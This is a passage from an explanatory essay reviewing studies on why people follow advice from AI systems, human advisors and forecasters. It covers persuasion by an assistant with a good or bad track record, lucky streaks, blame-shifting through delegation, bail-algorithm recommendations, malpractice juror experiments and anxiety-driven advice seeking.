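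The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it was right on all of the first four questions, half of them or none. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows the share of people who then switched to the assistant's answer, as a measure of how much its earlier record affected them.

| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Own answer to the last question | Advisor always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
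|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | Yes | Sure and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversations | No | Sure and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor | Yes | Sure | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | Sure | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, differed only in whether participants learned the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row. Because Jones and colleagues ran the two experiments at different times, they ran a third, with 420 students, and assigned feedback at random. The result was the same. Among students who got no feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 48% and the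 always-right one 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Feedback did not fully protect people either. After four straight errors, the user in the worked example would be almost 99% sure that an advisor was poor. In the first experiment, 61% of people took the always-wrong assistant's advice after the same number of errors. They had little confidence in their own answers, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. But they also rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and said that it was often incorrect, so failure to notice errors cannot fully explain why they followed its advice.

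The third experiment is the harder test, because participants had already answered the last question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Feedback cut the share misled by the always-wrong assistant to 21%. But when the assistant had been right four times before, 67% of people who got feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. People could learn from feedback how reliable the assistant had been so far, but not that its next answer would be an exception.

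It would be unfair to call everyone who followed the assistant's wrong answer gullible. The researchers had chosen the four earlier questions so that each participant was confidently wrong about two, then showed them this in feedback. Across the first survey questions, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who has just seen the assistant correct two of their firmest beliefs has good reason to doubt a third, so following it was a sensible strategy even though its answer was wrong.

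People without feedback noticed some of the false claims. In the third experiment's earlier conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet those who had resisted false answers were no more guarded on the last question. In terms of the four conditions, they caught the error but did not attribute it to the advisor. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

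A version of the third experiment replaced the conversation with one line stating the assistant's answer. Among people who received feedback, 25% followed the line if it had always been right and 6% if it had always been wrong. So conversation made the advice far more persuasive, but people could learn from a track record when there was no conversation. The researchers found flattery in many of the successful conversations, although they did not vary it experimentally.

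In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults online and had some of them play the advisor. Over all five questions, people ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. The AI already led on the first question, before either advisor had a record. When the advisor disagreed with the participant on that question, participants went with the AI 83% of the time and the human 50%. A perfect record then helped the AI much more than it helped the human. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors tends to start high and fall with bad experiences. They had expected people to start out wary and to trust the assistant more as it earned their trust.

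The human advisors in this comparison were other participants rather than professionals, and they often had to argue against their own answer. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. A doctor or an accountant would presumably have been more convincing. The experiment also left out the always-wrong advisor and gave everyone feedback, so it can't show whether people without feedback would notice an unreliable human advisor sooner than an unreliable AI.

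Other features of the experiments limit how far the results apply to ordinary use. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting, while people may use an assistant for years. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and nobody earned more for accuracy. The researchers also balanced the early questions so that participants were wrong on half of them and disagreed with the assistant on half, which kept them from judging the assistant against their own opinions, the method Pescetelli and Yeung describe. A user who knew the subject would probably notice sooner that an assistant was always wrong. On the other hand, participants received immediate, indisputable feedback, which most users do not get.

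### Lucky streaks

Even complete and accurate feedback can mislead a user who sees only a few results. If 1,024 people each guess five coin flips, about 32 will get all five right by chance. A user who checks every guess made by one of those 32 will find no mistakes.

A streak of correct predictions is stronger evidence of skill when skilled forecasters are more common. Suppose that 10 forecasters in every 1,000 are right 90% of the time and the other 990 guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time. About 6 of the skilled forecasters will get five predictions right in a row, and so will about 31 of the guessers. A forecaster with five straight successes is then only about 16% likely to be skilled. A class by Tetlock, published by Edge (2015), includes a similar point about contests, where it can be "statistically inevitable that someone was going to win."

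When an unreliable AI has many users, some of them will see only correct answers by chance. If a million people each ask ten questions of a system that is right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 6,000 of them will get ten correct answers and have no evidence from their own experience that it makes mistakes.

*Would you pay for transparently useless advice?* (Powdthavee and Riyanto, 2014) tested whether people would buy predictions after a streak of correct ones, even when they had every reason to know the predictions were worthless. The experiment gave 378 students in Thailand and Singapore tokens to bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins and took turns flipping them. For each flip, each student had a sealed envelope containing a prediction. They could pay 10 tokens to open it before betting, or open it free after the flip to see whether the prediction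 had been right.

The researchers divided the predictions so that half of the students got a correct one in the first round, half of those got another in the second, and so on. After four rounds, 23 students had seen four correct predictions. The magician Derren Brown used the same method on British television in 2008 to convince someone that he could predict horse races.

Most students sensibly declined the first prediction, which only 55 bought. Among the rest, about 9% of those whose first prediction was correct bought the second. By the fifth round, 43% of those who had seen four correct predictions were buying. Among students who had seen a mix of correct and incorrect predictions, the figure stayed between about 1% and 4%. Most buyers followed the prediction when they bet, and in the last three rounds buyers bet roughly 27% to 51% more than non-buyers. Students who did well on a paid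 test of probability were no less susceptible. Several buyers said they bought because the earlier predictions had been correct.

Buying a prediction could be reasonable for a student who suspected a trick. Suppose a student thinks there is a 1% chance that the experimenters can make every prediction come true. After four correct predictions, Bayes' rule raises that to about 14%. Since a winning bet paid double, the next prediction would then be worth buying for anyone betting more than about 72 tokens, and the students in Singapore had started with 300. Powdthavee and Riyanto acknowledge that such suspicion could have played a part, though buyers mostly cited the earlier correct predictions as their reason and did not mention trickery.

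A follow-up tested this by telling some people where the predictions came from. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore. Some saw a diagram of how the researchers had split the predictions, which made it plain that any streak was luck. Separately, some paid the 10 points to the experimenters as before, while others gave them to the charity CARE International in exchange for the prediction. These are the shares who paid or donated after a streak:

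| Condition | After three correct | After four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, no explanation | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Payment, randomness explained | 12% | 16% |
| Donation, no explanation | 68.4% | 90% |
| Donation, randomness explained | 31.6% | 45.5% |

The explanation cut demand by about half or slightly more under both framings, but many more people kept donating than kept buying. In a statistical model that allows for other differences between participants, three correct predictions had no detectable effect on buying in the next round among people given the explanation, but still raised donations by about 23.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people saw the gift as a way to keep their luck going. Some may have liked giving to charity, but that would not explain why they gave more after a streak of correct predictions.

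Only 44 students, about 11 in each of the four groups, saw four correct predictions, so the fall from 36.3% to 16% could reflect the choices of two or three people. The pattern is more convincing because it also appears after three correct predictions and because the earlier experiment found the same rise in buying after a streak.

Together, the coin experiments suggest that the students made these purchases mainly out of mistaken belief. Powdthavee and Riyanto raise other possible motives, such as wanting to blame the envelope for a bad bet or to feel in control. But students could also have blamed an envelope with a mixed record, and almost nobody bought one. However, the students were betting their own tokens and had no boss or client to answer to, so the experiments were unlikely to reveal blame-shifting.

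### How experts and audiences explain failure away

A long record should eventually expose a lucky forecaster, unless people find reasons not to count the misses. Tetlock studied how experts explain away their misses. According to Gardner and Tetlock, about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions, and the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. An article on vLex, a legal publications database, reports that experts who said they were 80% confident were right only about half the time.

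When Tetlock went back to the experts whose forecasts had failed, many defended their reasoning. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three of their defenses in its summary of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*: the forecast was only off on timing, the predicted event nearly happened, or the forecaster had bad luck. According to the vLex article, the "almost occurred" defense is one of the most popular. An expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would keep power could reply that the coup of August 1991 nearly saved it.

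Any one of these excuses may be true. A well-calibrated forecaster will be wrong in about 20 of 100 forecasts made at 80% confidence, and some events really do depend on small accidents. But bad luck cannot plausibly explain a record of 50 failures in 100 such forecasts. The excuses are also suspect if the expert counts near misses as partly right but does not count narrow successes as partly wrong.

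Gardner and Tetlock write that after a surprise, many pundits declare that it was inevitable and believe in hindsight that they saw it coming. An audience that has forgotten the original forecast cannot contradict them. Tetlock found that the least accurate experts tended to apply one big idea to everything and call outcomes certain or impossible. CXO Advisory notes that the media tend to seek out such people over more cautious ones.

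Institutions that buy forecasts could protect themselves by recording and scoring the predictions. Gardner and Tetlock observe that corporations and governments spend huge sums on forecasting but little or nothing on checking whether the forecasts are accurate. Scoring old forecasts costs very little compared with buying new ones, so a buyer who cared mainly about accuracy would have a strong reason to do it. Large organizations that go years without checking may therefore be choosing not to know, though they may also have failed to notice a problem because nobody has shown them a record that would alarm them.

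## How following AI advice shifts blame

Armstrong's main evidence that people buy forecasts to protect themselves from blame was a 1978 study by Joseph Cocozza and Henry Steadman. It covered New York courts, which relied on psychiatrists to predict whether mental patients would be dangerous. The courts accepted the psychiatrist's prediction 87% of the time, although many studies had found that psychiatrists could not predict this.

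Steadman's chapter in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* gives figures for what seems to be the same group, defendants whom New York courts had found unfit to stand trial for felonies. Psychiatrists' ratings of dangerousness did not predict which defendants would be arrested for a violent crime after release. Over three years, police arrested 14% of those rated dangerous (13 of 96) and 16% of those rated not dangerous (11 of 70) for such crimes.

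The courts may still have believed that psychiatrists could predict violence. Steadman writes that the public, judges and legislators almost all assumed they could. Mistakes were hard to see, because harmless patients in a locked ward have no chance to show that they are harmless. Cocozza and Steadman suggested that the courts' deference might reflect a belief in magic. The 87% figure therefore fits a failure to notice errors about as well as it fits a wish to avoid blame.

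One episode in Steadman's chapter fits the blame explanation better. In 1973 an Albany judge reluctantly released a defendant whom a hospital had returned as fit for trial, and within a month police arrested the man for a fatal stabbing. In an editorial on this and three similar cases, a local newspaper questioned the qualifications of the people running the state's mental health programs. The passage Steadman quotes does not criticize the judge.

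### Delegating an unfair choice

Laboratory experiments can measure blame more directly by letting people fine each other. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in groups of four with 20 points to divide, each point worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to the first and second players and 1 each to the other two. The first player could also let the second player choose. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take as many as seven points from the rest of the group.

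In another version, the first player could delegate only to a die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time. These are the average fines after an unfair split:

| Version | Who chose the unfair split | Fine for first player | Fine for second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to a person | First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegation to a person | Second player | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Delegation to a die | First player | 4.64 | 0.35 |
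| Delegation to a die | Die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person cut the first player's fine by about 70%. The players seem to have expected this, since 17% of first players delegated when nobody could impose fines and 56% did when fines were possible. Delegating also had the highest expected score, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, the losing players kept sparing those who had delegated, and delegation rose from 53% of choices in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

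Bartling and Fischbacher explain the fines by measuring responsibility as each player's share in raising the probability of the unfair result. Given the students' actual choices, that probability was about 39% before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the second player's unfair choice raised it to 100%. The first player therefore caused about 1 point of the 61-percentage-point increase, or 2%. But first players who delegated still received about a quarter of the fines imposed on the two players, so delegation did not remove all the blame.

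Players who delegated to a die were fined about a third less, even though the same measure assigns a die no responsibility and so implies that they should keep all the blame. Like a die, an algorithm gains nothing from the decision and can't be fined. But people design algorithms for particular tasks, so an angry observer has someone else to blame. *Hiding Behind Machines*, a report of another laboratory experiment, suggests that delegating to machines relieves decision-makers of guilt more easily than delegating to people does, which is the opposite of what the result with the die would lead one to expect.

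Taking advice also differs from delegating, because the person who takes advice can still reject it. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* describes an experiment in which people evaded blame by delegating to intermediaries who had no power, which suggests that observers do not look closely at who controls a decision. But a judge who reads a risk score still signs the order, so nobody else appears to have made the choice.

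Delegating also reduces the credit people get for a fair choice. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, found the same pattern of fines in an online version of the game. They then let the losing players hand out rewards, and first players earned more for choosing fairly themselves than for delegating to someone who chose fairly. Using an advisor to avoid blame should therefore appeal most to people whose failures attract more attention than their successes, such as judges who decide whom to release.

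### A model of a judge who fears blame

Bail judges in the United States often require money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) models a judge who cares only about damage to their reputation. If the judge requires money bail and the defendant stays in jail because they can't pay, the judge's reputation suffers some damage. If the judge releases the defendant without money bail and the defendant then misses court or is arrested again, the damage is much larger, because the decision looks like a mistake. If the defendant pays the bail and then offends, the judge's reputation suffers no damage, because the judge chose the strict option.

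The expected cost of money bail is the probability of detention times the cost of detention. The expected cost of lenient bail is the probability of misconduct times the cost of misconduct. The judge picks the cheaper option, and so requires money bail when

*detention cost / misconduct cost < misconduct probability / detention probability*

Suppose the detention cost is 1, the misconduct cost is 10, and a defendant who must pay bail has a 50% chance of staying in jail. Money bail then has an expected cost of 0.5. Lenient bail has a higher expected cost when the risk of misconduct exceeds 5%, so the judge requires money bail from every defendant above that level.

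Now suppose an algorithm recommends lenient bail and the judge can blame it if the defendant commits misconduct. This halves the judge's loss from misconduct, from 10 to 5, and raises the risk threshold for lenient bail to 10%. For a defendant with a 7% risk, the expected loss from lenient bail falls from 0.7 to 0.35. The judge would have made this defendant pay before the recommendation, but now grants lenient bail while still believing that the risk is 7%.

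The same behavior could have a different cause. Suppose the recommendation doesn't protect a judge who follows it, but doubles the penalty for detaining someone against it, from 1 to 2. The expected penalty for money bail rises from 0.5 to 1, and the threshold is again 10%. Someone who sees only the judge's decisions cannot tell whether the judge is protected for following advice or blamed more for overriding it.

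Albright's formal model includes only the first incentive, but the paper gives anecdotes for both. Judges in New York City routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee prosecutor set low bail for someone who went on to commit a lethal crime, and faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not match a risk assessment. A school therapist wondered how anyone could send a student away after an algorithm had rated that student high risk.

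### The Kentucky bail reform

Albright used a change in Kentucky law to test whether recommendations affect judges in this way. Starting in March 2011, the state scored defendants from 0 to 24 points on a checklist used to predict whether they would miss court or be arrested again. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention whether the risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge decided on bail within a few minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk."

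The state did not change how it calculated the scores. If recommendations matter only for the information they carry, this one should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. Lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants if a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so they served as a comparison group.

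Of the about 131,000 cases in the data, 90% were low or moderate risk, but only 32% of all defendants had received lenient bail before the law. The legislature was therefore asking judges to be far more lenient than they had been. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants receiving lenient bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants.

That rise of about 50% overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated how often judges had already considered it by comparing defendants near the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. Being labeled low risk raised the chance of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already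 been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the chance of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points for defendants just below the high-risk line. Since 16% of defendants at that line received lenient bail, this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

The 80% figure is rough because it is the ratio of two estimates, and the earlier one rests on less than three months of cases. Another check, which does not depend on that figure, is to look at defendants with no risk factors and a misdemeanor charge. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient bail for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

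So the recommendation changed decisions without giving most judges new information about risk. The link to blame is less direct, because Albright did not observe anyone blaming a judge or ask judges what they feared. The recommendation came from the legislature, and some judges may have followed it out of respect for the law, or because they took it as the state's view of how much risk was acceptable. Others may have found it easier to follow it than to give a reason for departing from it. Albright says only that the results are "consistent with" reduced liability. The abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's website refers more broadly to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions."

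Albright cites two other findings that are consistent with this. Bail judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, perhaps because the judges fear being next in the news. When US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool, the release rate fell by half, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

The Kentucky results measure reliance, but they don't establish overreliance because they don't show whether the additional lenient decisions were mistakes. A legislature that thought judges were too strict would count those decisions as a success.

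### Withholding some recommendations

Albright describes a more general model, by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, in which recommendations change what decision-makers prefer as well as what they believe. The decision-maker treats the recommendation as a default and faces a penalty for departing from it. The penalty may be institutional, such as an audit triggered by overriding the algorithm. It may also be psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and they measure losses against the recommendation. In either case, they follow the algorithm more often than their own information warrants.

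McLaughlin and Spiess propose an algorithm that gives a recommendation only when it is confident that following the recommendation would improve on what the person would decide alone. They prove that, within their model, this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee.

An algorithm can help more if it gives no advice on the cases it handles badly. Suppose a judge working alone decides 80% of both routine and unusual cases correctly. An algorithm is right on 95% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones, and the judge is too afraid of blame ever to override it. Out of 60 routine and 40 unusual cases, the judge alone would get 80 right. Following the algorithm every time would get 57 + 28 = 85 right. If the algorithm gave no advice on the unusual cases, the judge would decide those alone, and the total would be 57 + 32 = 89.

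Applying the rule requires knowing where the algorithm does worse than the people using it, which takes a record of the decisions they made without it. The rule also discards information that a less fearful judge could have used. Kentucky's law happened to leave high-risk cases without a recommendation, and judges' decisions in those cases hardly changed.

### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

If following advice protects people, observers should blame them less when the advice is wrong. Bernstein and colleagues tested this with mock jurors in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, described in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Participants read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682). The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows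 the share of jurors who sided with the patient.

| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, low miss rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, high false-alarm rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Comparing the results with those from the group without AI separates the two incentives. In the brain bleed case, the share of jurors siding with the patient was 6.3 percentage points lower when the AI agreed with the radiologist, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 16.6 points higher when the AI disagreed, which was significant. For lung cancer, the corresponding differences were 1.7 and 13.5 points. Jurors blamed the radiologist more for missing what the AI had caught, but an AI that made the same mistake did little to reduce the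 blame.

Disclosing the AI's error rates changed both results. Some jurors learned that only 1% of the scans the AI cleared contained an abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, 34.0% of them sided with the patient, 22 points fewer than without AI. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large with roughly 130 people in each group. An AI's agreement can protect a doctor when jurors know that the AI seldom misses anything. Jurors who learned that half of the AI's alarms were false did not place extra blame on the doctor for missing a flagged bleed. Both disclosures also shifted opinion toward the doctor in the lung cancer case, but by less.

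Unlike most advice, an AI's flag on a scan is evidence that the bleed was visible, so jurors may conclude that a careful radiologist would have seen it. Jurors who know that half the flags are false have less reason to conclude this. A judge who disagrees with an algorithm's prediction that a defendant will reoffend has not overlooked anything on a screen. Disagreeing with the AI may therefore increase blame more for a radiologist than for someone who overrides a forecast.

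The vignettes also do not test whether following advice protects a doctor. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, jurors did not necessarily think the radiologist had relied on the AI.

### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults as mock jurors. In the case they judged, an AI system recommended a chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg every three weeks. The doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one, and the treatment harmed the patient. Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would face more liability, because malpractice law favors standard care.

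In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts they appoint. Their final samples were 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at German academic hospitals. In both studies, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the decision was one a reasonable doctor could have made. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

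| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The journal prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

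Both teams emphasize that doctors who accepted standard advice got better ratings than those who rejected it. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives five times the normal dose, and people may object to the dose itself. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose better isolates the AI's influence. For either dose, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and raised US ratings by 0.42 points in 2023.

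The AI's support still helped American doctors, but only about a third as much as in the earlier study. Tacconelli and colleagues present their US results as a replication, and the overall pattern held, but the size of the effect also matters to a doctor deciding how much protection to expect. The recruitment panel and the wording of the question differed slightly between the studies, which may account for some of the drop.

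The German results were less consistent. The AI's support made a clear difference among doctors only for the nonstandard dose (0.76 points), and among adults only for the standard dose (0.30 points). So a German doctor who expects a court-appointed expert to review an unusual treatment has some reason to want an AI's support.

Tobia and colleagues also point out that jurors gave their best ratings to doctors who had accepted advice that harmed the patient, and worse ratings to doctors who had rejected advice that would have been right. If jurors disliked algorithms that make mistakes, they should have been harder on the doctors who trusted one. Such judgments would protect doctors from blame for relying too much on AI, while leaving patients at risk.

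Neither team included a doctor who had no AI, a limitation Tobia and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. An American doctor who gave the standard dose in 2020 scored 5.77 when the AI supported that choice and 4.55 when it advised against it. That gap could be mostly protection for following the AI or mostly extra blame for overriding it, depending on whether a doctor without AI would have scored close to 4.55 or close to 5.77.

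### A judge who follows an algorithm

The legal scholar Harry Surden has described how a judge might reason about a risk score. If the judge releases a high-risk defendant who then commits a crime, critics can point to the score in the record. According to Surden, "the safer route for the judge is to simply adopt the automated recommendation." Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested a very similar scenario on the American public in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*.

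In the vignette, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another crash and kills a pedestrian. The judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advice is either probation, which the judge accepts, or prison, which the judge rejects. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge. The first study pooled two US samples, with about 2,800 people in total.

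Judges who agreed with the algorithm received about 9 points more blame, on a 100-point scale, than judges who decided alone, and judges who overrode it received about 6 points more. The difference between those two figures was not statistically significant, although the effects Surden describes should have led participants to blame judges more for ignoring a warning that came true than for following bad advice. An algorithm's advice had no more effect than a probation officer's. Participants blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

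A second study, with 1,423 people, found no significant difference between judges who agreed with the algorithm, overrode it or decided alone, so the small increases in the first study may have been due to chance. But if following an algorithm gave judges much protection, at least one of the studies should have found it.

Ozer and colleagues looked for an explanation in the second study. People who thought the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgment assigned more blame, and they were more likely to think so when the judge had agreed with the algorithm. Some remarked that judges "hold the office." On this account, pointing to the algorithm can backfire because the judge seems to be admitting to not having done the job. The researchers warn that the statistical method behind this finding is open to criticism and that the result was not very robust.

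When the judge overrode the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. For most of the sample, trust was too low for overriding the algorithm to bring more blame than deciding without its advice. A judge who worries about criticism from lawyers and academics might therefore have more reason to defer to the algorithm than one who worries about voters in general.

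Jurors and the public may disagree partly because they answered different questions. In the medical studies, jurors judged whether a doctor had met a professional standard, and using an approved tool in the usual way is evidence of that. In the study of judges, members of the public said how much they blamed a public official for a death. Someone can believe that a judge acted reasonably and still hold the judge responsible for the result.

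### Which incentive has better support

There is better evidence that people are blamed more for overriding AI than that they are blamed less for following it, mainly because the radiology study included a group without AI and found the extra blame in both of its cases. But this evidence concerns errors in reading scans. Ozer and colleagues, who studied forecasts of what a defendant will do, found little sign of either effect. There is strong evidence that delegating to another person reduces blame, as in Bartling and Fischbacher's game. With AI, this protection appeared clearly only when jurors knew that the AI rarely missed a brain bleed.

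Armstrong's explanation that clients buy forecasts to avoid blame works only if they expect less blame with an advisor than without one. Extra blame for overriding advice gives them no reason to buy it, since the easiest way to avoid that blame is to have no advisor. It can only explain why people follow an AI they already have, perhaps because their employer installed it.

Judging by the brain-bleed figures, an AI could even leave a radiologist worse off. When a radiologist misses a bleed, 50% of jurors side with the patient if the AI missed it too, and 72.9% do if the AI flagged it. If the AI flags more than about 28% of the bleeds the radiologist misses, the average share of jurors siding with the patient exceeds the 56.3% who would do so without AI. The AI would also help the radiologist catch some bleeds, and the resulting drop in lawsuits could easily outweigh this. But a radiologist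 who has to use the AI has a clear motive to act on every flag, including the false ones.

Decision-makers' expectations of how observers will react may matter more than the reactions themselves. A judge sets bail before anyone has reacted, so a judge who believes that overriding an algorithm would end their career has reason to follow it, even if voters would not care. The students in Bartling and Fischbacher's game delegated more when they faced fines, and their expectations turned out to be right. The therapist Albright quotes might be wrong about how much blame would follow, but would still act on the fear. Tacconelli and colleagues add that malpractice law may affect doctors indirectly, through hospital policies and insurers' risk management. A hospital's lawyer who overestimates the legal risk of overriding AI could then influence hundreds of doctors who have never considered how jurors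 would react.

Such expectations are hard to correct through experience because few decisions end in a disaster that makes the news or a lawsuit that reaches a jury. A judge who always follows the algorithm never learns how people would have reacted if the judge had overridden it, and can keep believing that following it is the safe choice.

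## How advice relieves anxiety whether or not it is accurate

People can want a forecast even when they don't have to justify their decisions to anyone. Unlike a judge who fears blame, a patient waiting a week for a biopsy result fears the disease. If a confident prediction eases that fear, the patient benefits immediately but won't learn whether the prediction was right until the result arrives.

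### From worry to asking again

Under the proposed mechanism, uncertainty about an outcome causes distress, and a definite prediction reduces it at once. That relief leads the person to ask for another prediction the next time they feel anxious. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means repeating a behavior because it removed something unpleasant. The person learns whether the prediction was accurate only later, if at all, so errors do little to weaken the habit.

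Each part of this account needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Distress sends people to advisors | People whom researchers make anxious, chosen at random, seek more advice than calm people |
| A prediction lowers distress | Anxiety falls more after a prediction than after a neutral message of the same length |
| Relief makes people ask again | People who felt more relief come back more often, even when the predictions they got were equally accurate |
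| Late feedback protects the habit | People come back less often if they learn quickly that the predictions were wrong |

A prediction can relieve anxiety without being accurate, but probably only if the person believes it. A nervous flyer would take little comfort from a safety forecast that they knew came from a coin toss. By contrast, a manager can cite a forecast to avoid blame even if they privately think it is worthless. Relief alone therefore probably can't sustain reliance. It gives people a reason to ask for predictions, and they can keep believing the answers when they don't notice the errors.

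Some of the comfort may also come from the advisor's manner. *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* proposes that anxious people want emotional support from an advisor as well as help with thinking, and that a benevolent advisor can provide that support. The comfort it brings could last even if the advisor's prediction turns out to be wrong.

### Anxious people and bad advice

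*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012), reprinted in Brooks's doctoral thesis, *Worry at Work* (2013), describes eight experiments on how anxiety affects the use of advice. In the first, 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs. They then watched either a mountain-climbing accident from the film *Vertical Limit* or a documentary about fish. Before guessing again, they could ask to see another participant's estimates. Of those who watched the accident, 90% asked, compared with 72% of those who watched the fish. The anxious students who asked also moved further toward the advice, with an average weight of advice of 0.55, against 0.39 for the calm ones.

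The advice in that experiment was good, so following it was no mistake. Later experiments varied its quality. In one, 118 students estimated the value of coins in a jar. The researchers told some of them that their advisor's past estimates had come within 25 cents of the truth 80% of the time, and told the others that this had happened 50% of the time. Everyone saw the same advice. Calm students gave the better advisor a weight of 0.34 and the worse one 0.11. Anxious students gave the better advisor 0.56 and the worse one 0.60, so the advisor's record made no real difference to them.

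The advisor with the 50% record was very good at this task. In a pilot study, people's guesses averaged $2.30 too low, with a standard deviation of about $3.80. If those guesses followed a bell curve, only about 4% of them came within 25 cents of the right answer, while the advisor did so half the time. That advice deserved a lot of weight, so the calm students relied on it too little, and the anxious students, who might appear to have relied on it too much, were closer to the best policy.

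An experiment with 189 students is a better test of overreliance. Some received estimates that were, on average, $5.29 too high or $9.90 too low. Calm students gave these estimates less weight than reasonable ones, while anxious students did not. But the difference in how the two groups responded to advice quality was only marginally significant.

Gino and colleagues argue that anxiety made people less confident in their own judgment, so they gave more weight to someone else's. This explanation does not require advice to relieve anxiety, and the researchers did not test whether receiving advice made anyone feel better. The students' anxiety came from a film or an unpleasant memory, so an estimate of some coins was unlikely to resolve it.

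There is also a serious question about the data. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that Gino had manipulated data in at least four studies, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies misconduct, and GBH News does not connect this paper with the findings. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data for their joint papers, Brooks and Schweitzer both said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments. For the other three, including the one with the 80% and 50% advisors, they said they did not know. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results.

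In an experiment where students took advice on a math problem, the paper also describes the anxious students as less confident but reports a higher average confidence for them, 3.62 against 3.00. This may be a misprint, but the two co-authors have no data to check it against. Until independent researchers repeat these experiments, they are weak evidence even for the modest claim that anxiety makes people seek more advice.

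### Expert advice in a brain scanner

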